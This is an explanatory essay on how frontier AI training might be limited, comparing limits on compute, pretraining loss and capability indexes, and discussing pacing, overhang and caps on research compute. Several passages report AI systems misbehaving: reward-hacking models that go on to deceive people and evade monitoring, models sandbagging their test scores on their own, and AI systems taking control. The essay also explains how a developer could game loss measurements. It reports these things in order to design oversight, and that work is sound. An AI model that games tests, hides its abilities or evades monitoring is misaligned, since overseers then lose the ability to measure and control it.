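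Nobody knows the floor either, so it is hard to say how far away the next range is. Suppose α is 0.15 on OpenAI's test too. If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three times as much effective compute. If it were 0.6, the same step would take about 46 times as much. Both floors are invented, but they show how little a regulator can infer from a gap of 0.07 about the time left to prepare.

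### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss curve and welcoming the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan objected to loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
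|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The problem was worst between 2023 and late 2025. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrain more of today's progress than it would have two years ago.

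Part of the flat stretch may be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Ord also suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. Kaplan's comparison is less exposed to the tokenizer problem because it begins with GPT-4o.

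Kaplan also worries that developers who can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring in other situations.

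That is good evidence that careless reinforcement learning can be dangerous, but better pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they write out less of their reasoning. Pachocki expects this problem to get worse, and expects models to become more aware of being tested. Loss may therefore be a better measure of how hard a model is to monitor than of what it can do, which would make it suitable for a limit tied to progress in monitoring. Neither company has published a comparison of the two dangers in equally capable models.

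### Comparing and manipulating scores

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Kaplan warns that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves, not their levels.

Different tokenizers distort the comparison further. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models first. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is easy. The arithmetic is easy, since dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example a loss of 0.2 per character.

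Supplying the test text is also manageable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily make one dataset for all companies. The body would have to keep the text secret so that developers don't train on it by accident.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. A developer under a loss limit wants its model to look worse than it is, and perplexity is easy to inflate. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that at once, but a developer could be subtler. If a model gave one correct token in a hundred a probability 55 times too low, its average loss would rise by 0.04. That could raise a forbidden loss of 0.68 to a permitted 0.72, perhaps with little harm to the model's useful work.

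Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train a copy of the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have honest reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to change its tokenizer, and either could alter the score.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage performance on a given dataset, but thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most alternatives. A compute limit is less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

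### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

The best evidence comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study posted on 30 November. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the base model behind each one. The test text was newer than any of the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for tokenizers. A simple formula then predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its base model's loss and its release date:

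ECI score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c*, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If that carried over to the leading companies, a loss limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this could still be worthwhile.

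The result also answers one criticism of OpenAI's graph. Ord had objected that testing on code favours recent models, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov tried web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference.

Whether the 52% figure would hold under an actual limit is much less certain. The study covers only 19 models and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for Ivanov's machine. Restricting the analysis to models from a single laboratory changed the estimate more than other checks did, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. Closed models may also behave differently.

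If pretraining were capped, developers would spend more on post-training and inference, and capability at a fixed loss could rise faster than it has so far. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. On the other hand, some developers train open-weight models on the outputs of stronger closed ones, and a limit that applied to everyone would slow the closed models' improvement too. Ivanov describes the halving as the most that a limit could achieve, but slower progress in the closed models could make the slowdown larger.

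A compute limit might slow frontier progress about as much as a loss limit. The 2025 paper behind the ECI's method implies that a little over half of frontier progress would continue if training compute stayed constant. A loss limit should be stricter, since it also blocks gains from better pretraining algorithms and data. The figures are probably similar because they cover different periods, with most of the earlier paper's data coming from before reasoning models.

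### Capability indexes

An index measures the finished model, including whatever post-training added. The ECI's method treats each benchmark as having a difficulty, *D*, and each model as having a capability, *C*, on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model ten points stronger should score 73% and one ten points weaker 27%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known results at once. We can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

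An index is good for following trends but awkward as a legal trigger. One calculation produces all the scores, so new results can change an old model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's index and 179 on Anthropic's, so a limit of 176 would stop it only under Anthropic's index. That five-point gap equals more than four months of progress at the recent pace of reasoning models.

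An average also hides the abilities that regulators most want to find. A model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else could score lower than a harmless all-rounder. The score also depends on how many tokens testers let the model use, and it can be measured only after training. Companies now want high scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make an unreleased model score lower. A model that recognised the test might also lower its own score without being told to.

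Anthropic already bases one threshold on how fast overall capability improves, rather than on its level. Under its current policy, the threshold is met if capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, doubling a rate of ninefold effective scaleup per year gives 81-fold, which is two years of growth in one. An earlier wording could be misread as doubling the productivity of researchers.

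On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet this threshold. The next day the company declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it was judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

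A threshold of this kind can therefore give warning before the dangerous model exists, which a test can't. But the warning depends on a company's forecast of its own progress. Under Anthropic's policy, reaching the threshold leads to more security, record-keeping and testing. A company would have much more reason to make a modest forecast if the forecast could stop its work.

### Ranking the measures

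| Measure | Advance knowledge | Comparability between firms | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1st: follows from the training plan | 1st: one counting rule can cover everyone | 1st: using less makes a worse model |
| Pretraining loss | 2nd: forecast before a run, measured during it | 3rd: needs shared text and a tokenizer correction | 2nd: easy to worsen, but auditors can examine the training |
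| Effective compute | 3rd: needs a forecast and a conversion | 4th: each firm has its own reference method | 4th: depends on a disputed estimate |
| Capability index | 4th: needs a finished model | 2nd: an outsider can give every model the same tests | 3rd: a model or its developer can hold back |

The second- and third-ranked measures are close in how well they resist manipulation, because auditors could also train a model further to uncover abilities hidden during benchmark tests. Raw compute ranks first on all three criteria, but it tracks ability least well, which is why people look for alternatives.

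A loss limit is more useful alongside a compute limit than in place of one. It would catch models that stay under the compute limit because their pretraining was efficient. It would miss gains from reinforcement learning, but the EU and California count the compute used for that. A developer could still evade both limits by finding more efficient post-training or by running its models for longer, so some measure of the finished model would still be needed. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues would support a loss limit by itself, provided that a reasonable third party judged whether companies kept to it. Pachocki's essay does not name a loss limit.

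## Where should a limit be set, and how could it be revised or lifted?

Nobody can calculate the right compute limit, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. The choice depends on how much risk people will accept and how highly they value the models they would give up. Regulators would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. They would have to remove it gradually, since a sudden end could let developers make several years of progress in a few months.

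### Choosing a number under uncertainty

Suppose a regulator believes that a dangerous system would take between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP to train with today's methods, and considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Two of the six steps lie below 10^26, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP leaves a one-in-three chance that developers could legally train a dangerous system. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed falls 36-fold in two years, or about 1.56 tenfold steps. The chance then rises to (2 + 1.56) / 6, or about 59%.

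The same calculation for other limits and rates gives:

| Limit | Today | After two years, threefold gains | After two years, sixfold gains | After two years, tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0% | 16% | 26% | 33% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 17% | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33% | 49% | 59% | 67% |

These figures are the chances that the rules would allow a dangerous training run, not that anyone would carry one out. They depend heavily on the assumed range. If the top of the range were 10^35 instead of 10^30, today's chance under a limit of 10^26 would be 18%.

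Experience with existing models should also change the regulator's beliefs. Developers have already trained models with about 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator who thinks those models are not dangerous enough to justify a halt can rule out the two lowest steps and start the range at 10^26. A limit of 10^26 then carries no risk on the first day, but a 39% risk after two years of sixfold annual gains. A limit of 10^24 carries no risk for the first 2.6 years, until the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold. On these beliefs, the reason to set a limit far below the frontier is to keep a safety margin as algorithms improve.

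### The case for a limit below the frontier

MIRI compares frontier AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It therefore proposes a limit below the scale of the largest existing models, although at the time of the proposal it did not think those models were dangerous enough to stop.

MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a huge amount of value. But it thought frontier models might be close to having some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expects that inspectors would find it harder to verify a ban on AI research if AI systems able to do that research became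 widespread.

The right number also depends on the limit's purpose. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and hopes the dangerous level is well above today's models. Someone who mainly fears job losses might want a limit low enough to stop anyone from training a more capable model, since even a small improvement could put people out of work.

The fog comparison leaves out what people would lose if AI development stopped. Amodei, who also wants slower progress, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, but benefits that large probably require better ones.

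A halt might also last longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter". wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that people would forget about such a valuable technology for long, and thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. Neither cites a comparable technology that a government stopped and later allowed again, so both are guessing about how hard it would be to restart AI development.

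Under the first set of beliefs above, each tenfold cut in the limit reduces the risk by the same 17 percentage points, as long as the limit stays within the assumed range, but the burden of each cut differs. In April 2025, lowering a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have affected about 28 more public models, mostly from large companies. A further cut to 10^24 would have affected perhaps 20 to 70 more, including some that cost only a few million dollars to train. Someone who expects a dangerous system to cause extinction will probably think both cuts worthwhile, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable disaster may accept only the first, or neither.

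### Tiers, tests and relative limits

A tiered system avoids relying on a single number. Both MIRI's treaty and the two-threshold design on LessWrong have a middle band in which training runs are allowed but inspectors monitor them. If a run in this band produced a surprisingly capable model, negotiators would have a reason to lower the upper limit.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development with a progressive tax on compute use below the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would be a backstop in case a company evaded the first cap. The caps are meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax is meant for those that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. However, a rich company might pay the tax rather than use less compute.

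Another option is to pause each training run at set amounts of compute until the model passes tests. A developer could train to 10^26 FLOP, let auditors test a saved copy, and continue to 2 × 10^26 if they approved. This would block fewer harmless models than a fixed ceiling. Testing more often would make new abilities less likely to appear unnoticed, but it would also interrupt training more.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls such designs "conditional pacing" and points out that they still need most of the inspection a fixed limit needs. While a run waits for approval, somebody has to check that no other data centre is secretly continuing it.

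Many people in the AI industry favour a similar rule based on a safety case, an argument by the developer that its model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to approve models, and Westover expects them to give official approval to dangerous ones. The objection is weaker if the run stays stopped until the auditors are convinced, though they would still have to resist the pressure.

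A limit could also depend on the size of the largest existing run. Kumar and Manning's relative reporting rule, for example, could reset every three months. They say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

A government could keep a relative limit from staying fixed at its starting point by letting the largest run grow by a set factor each year. Suppose it allowed 1.5-fold growth a year and algorithms improved sixfold a year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold a year, compared with about 28-fold if runs kept growing at their earlier rate of 4.6-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about two-thirds of its normal speed. If the largest run were frozen instead, progress would continue at a little over half its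 normal speed.

The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret. Unless the rule excluded illegal runs, one violation could raise the limit for everyone.

### What experts would use each threshold for

The most detailed evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford University. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

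The survey distinguished capability thresholds, which take a developer's protections into account, from "red lines", which mark abilities that are unacceptable whatever the protections.

| Use of the threshold | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Find systems that need more scrutiny | Training compute | 0.68 |
| Decide when a system needs more protections | Capability | 1.21 |
| Decide whether to release a system | Capability | 0.79 |
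| Decide whether to pause development | Capability | 0.50 |
| Decide whether to pause development | Red line | 0.93 |
| Decide whether to withdraw or shut down a released system | Red line | 1.07 |

Respondents were lukewarm about having compute thresholds at all (0.28) and agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether crossing a compute threshold should pause development, but the answers suggest that most respondents would have opposed a halt based on compute alone.

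Respondents preferred checks before release (1.46) to checks before training (0.46), although early warning is the main advantage of a compute limit. They tended to reject a single compute threshold (−0.53) but had no clear view on whether there should be at least two (0.24). The statement about having at least two also had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 14%.

People from private companies mildly disagreed with using compute even to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain some of the difference. The survey is also two years old and was conducted just as the first reasoning models appeared. It was based on the assumption that some kind of threshold was worth having.

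### Who could change the number?

To keep pace with algorithms that improve threefold to sixfold a year, a regulator would have to halve the limit every five to eight months. Most governments work more slowly than that. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but it hasn't done so in the 15 months since reports of a planned revision. At those rates of improvement, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about fourfold to ninefold in that time. Kumar and Manning note that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could also have raised or lowered the threshold in its export rule.

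An agency with its own authority could act faster. So could the head of the technical body in MIRI's treaty, who could make temporary changes. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland, who quotes the proposal, says a qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. Amodei also wants a well-defined process for deciding to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own risks.

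Lifland and colleagues would revise their limits on compute shares according to measured capabilities, using an index that includes some private benchmarks. Their most ambitious option limits risk directly. For example, outside assessors might have to estimate existential risk at less than 1% per month, which would still allow about 11% over a year. They consider a well-run version of this ideal, but warn that subjective estimates are more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A compute limit is cruder, but officials can't weaken it without changing a published number or the rules for counting compute.

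Whoever sets the threshold will face pressure, as the European Commission already has from France and Germany. Companies want to recover their spending on chips, and governments fear falling behind rivals. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They opposed leaving the decision to companies alone (−1.43) or governments alone (−0.42), and preferred a panel that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

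A large panel might take too long to agree on a reduction. The limit could fall automatically on a schedule unless the panel voted against a reduction, so delay would no longer favour companies that wanted a higher limit. The panel would still have to correct the schedule if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected.

### What happens when a limit ends?

Some critics argue that a limit only postpones progress and makes it more sudden. While the limit applies, companies may accumulate chips, algorithms or other means of progress that they can't fully use. This build-up, called an overhang, could let them improve their models very quickly once the limit ends.

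AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a limit is lifted. Developers could immediately catch up to where they would have been without the limit, or they could resume at the old rate, so that a two-year limit delays everything by two years. According to the essay, the likely outcome is between the two. Developers are unlikely to catch up fully, partly because they learn from each large run how to do the next, and partly because better models attract the money and researchers needed for further progress.

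A limit on single training runs can create a large overhang, a stock of chips that could be used for much bigger runs once the limit is lifted, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers. A company whose compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the median rate in Kumar and Manning's forecast, would have 17 times as much after two years. If a limit of 10^26 FLOP were then lifted, the company could train a model with 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in the time a 10^26 FLOP run took two years earlier.

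Unused algorithms can build up too. Lifland warns of a "software overhang" if companies delay training but continue their research. Rivals could steal the unused methods, and progress could jump when training resumed. A compute limit should cause a smaller overhang than a complete stop on training, because developers could use many of the new methods in smaller runs. The methods left unused would mostly be those that work only at larger scale.

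Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A limit on pretraining loss leaves companies with better algorithms they are not allowed to use. A cap on research compute leaves them with chips they could quickly return to research. A rule that delays the use of new models leaves them with more capable models already built. In their view, an overhang makes a policy harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. It also does no harm if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually.

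Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months of normal progress away. A limit stops progress for 24 months, and developers then advance at three times the normal speed. They reach the dangerous level after 28 months instead of 12, but society has only four months, rather than 12, to study the new models as they improve. The limit has added 24 months of work with existing models and removed eight months of work with newer ones. It is worthwhile if a month with the newer models is worth less than three months with the existing ones.

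A six-month limit could gain nothing. If developers then moved at triple speed, they would be back on their original path nine months after the limit began and would reach the dangerous level after 12, as they would have without the limit. People would have the same total time to prepare, but would spend more of it with older models. AI Impacts expects safety work to be most valuable near the end, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones. An overhang therefore does the most damage when the limit is short.

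A limit could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country made a breakthrough. AI Impacts suggests planning for what follows, perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually. If the ceiling doubled every three months, for example, it would take 20 months to go from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, leaving time to study each new generation of models.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody knows when extra time will be most useful. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. A country that halted could end up in that position if its rivals kept training larger models, but this is less of a concern if everyone obeys the same limit.

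The fear of an overhang conflicts with wolajacy's fear of an AI winter. If investment collapsed, companies would lack the spare chips for a sudden jump, and if they kept buying chips during the halt, restarting would be easy.

### Capping research compute instead

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would begin with regular, audited disclosures of how companies use their chips. In its hypothetical example, the share of compute used for capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safety research and misuse detection also get more compute.

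The disclosures would work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. People and AI systems classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and convert different chips to a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

Any work that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made AI safer. In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that a company had classified as other work. These descriptions would first appear in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in documents that carry heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

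Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, progress accelerates rapidly as AI systems take over AI research. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the year to establish a more lasting arrangement, such as an international treaty.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. A cut from 66% to 15% reduces research compute to less than a quarter of its old level. If a company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, its research compute would return to that level in about a year. To keep it lower after that, the cap would have to tighten or total compute would have to grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the effect of slower growth. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that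 AI can complete. But the model assumes that software can't keep accelerating without more compute, and many people fear that it will.

The estimate of a year is uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), written by someone outside the AI Futures Project, adapts the project's forecasting model and changes how quickly AI learns to judge which research has real value. Changing this one disputed assumption moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a bigger shift than the proposed cap produced.

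Auditors would also find the cap hard to enforce. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. Such a company might do research on chips the auditors don't know about, or describe capabilities work as something else. With stronger auditing, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

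Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict the models that companies use internally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as restricting internal use, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and restrictions on internal use help more in the long run. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei suggests would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

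Compute for safety research may not have to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can instead take it from the compute used to serve customers. Doing so early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the risk by less than about one additional percentage point. But the regulator in the model sets a deadline for every new capability, so the result is weak evidence about a policy meant to delay capabilities for many years.

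A cap that applied only in the United States could also help China catch up. Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But heulimately says this advantage could shrink if China combined its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. The cap's overhang would also offer protection, because American companies would have chips they could return to research if China drew close.
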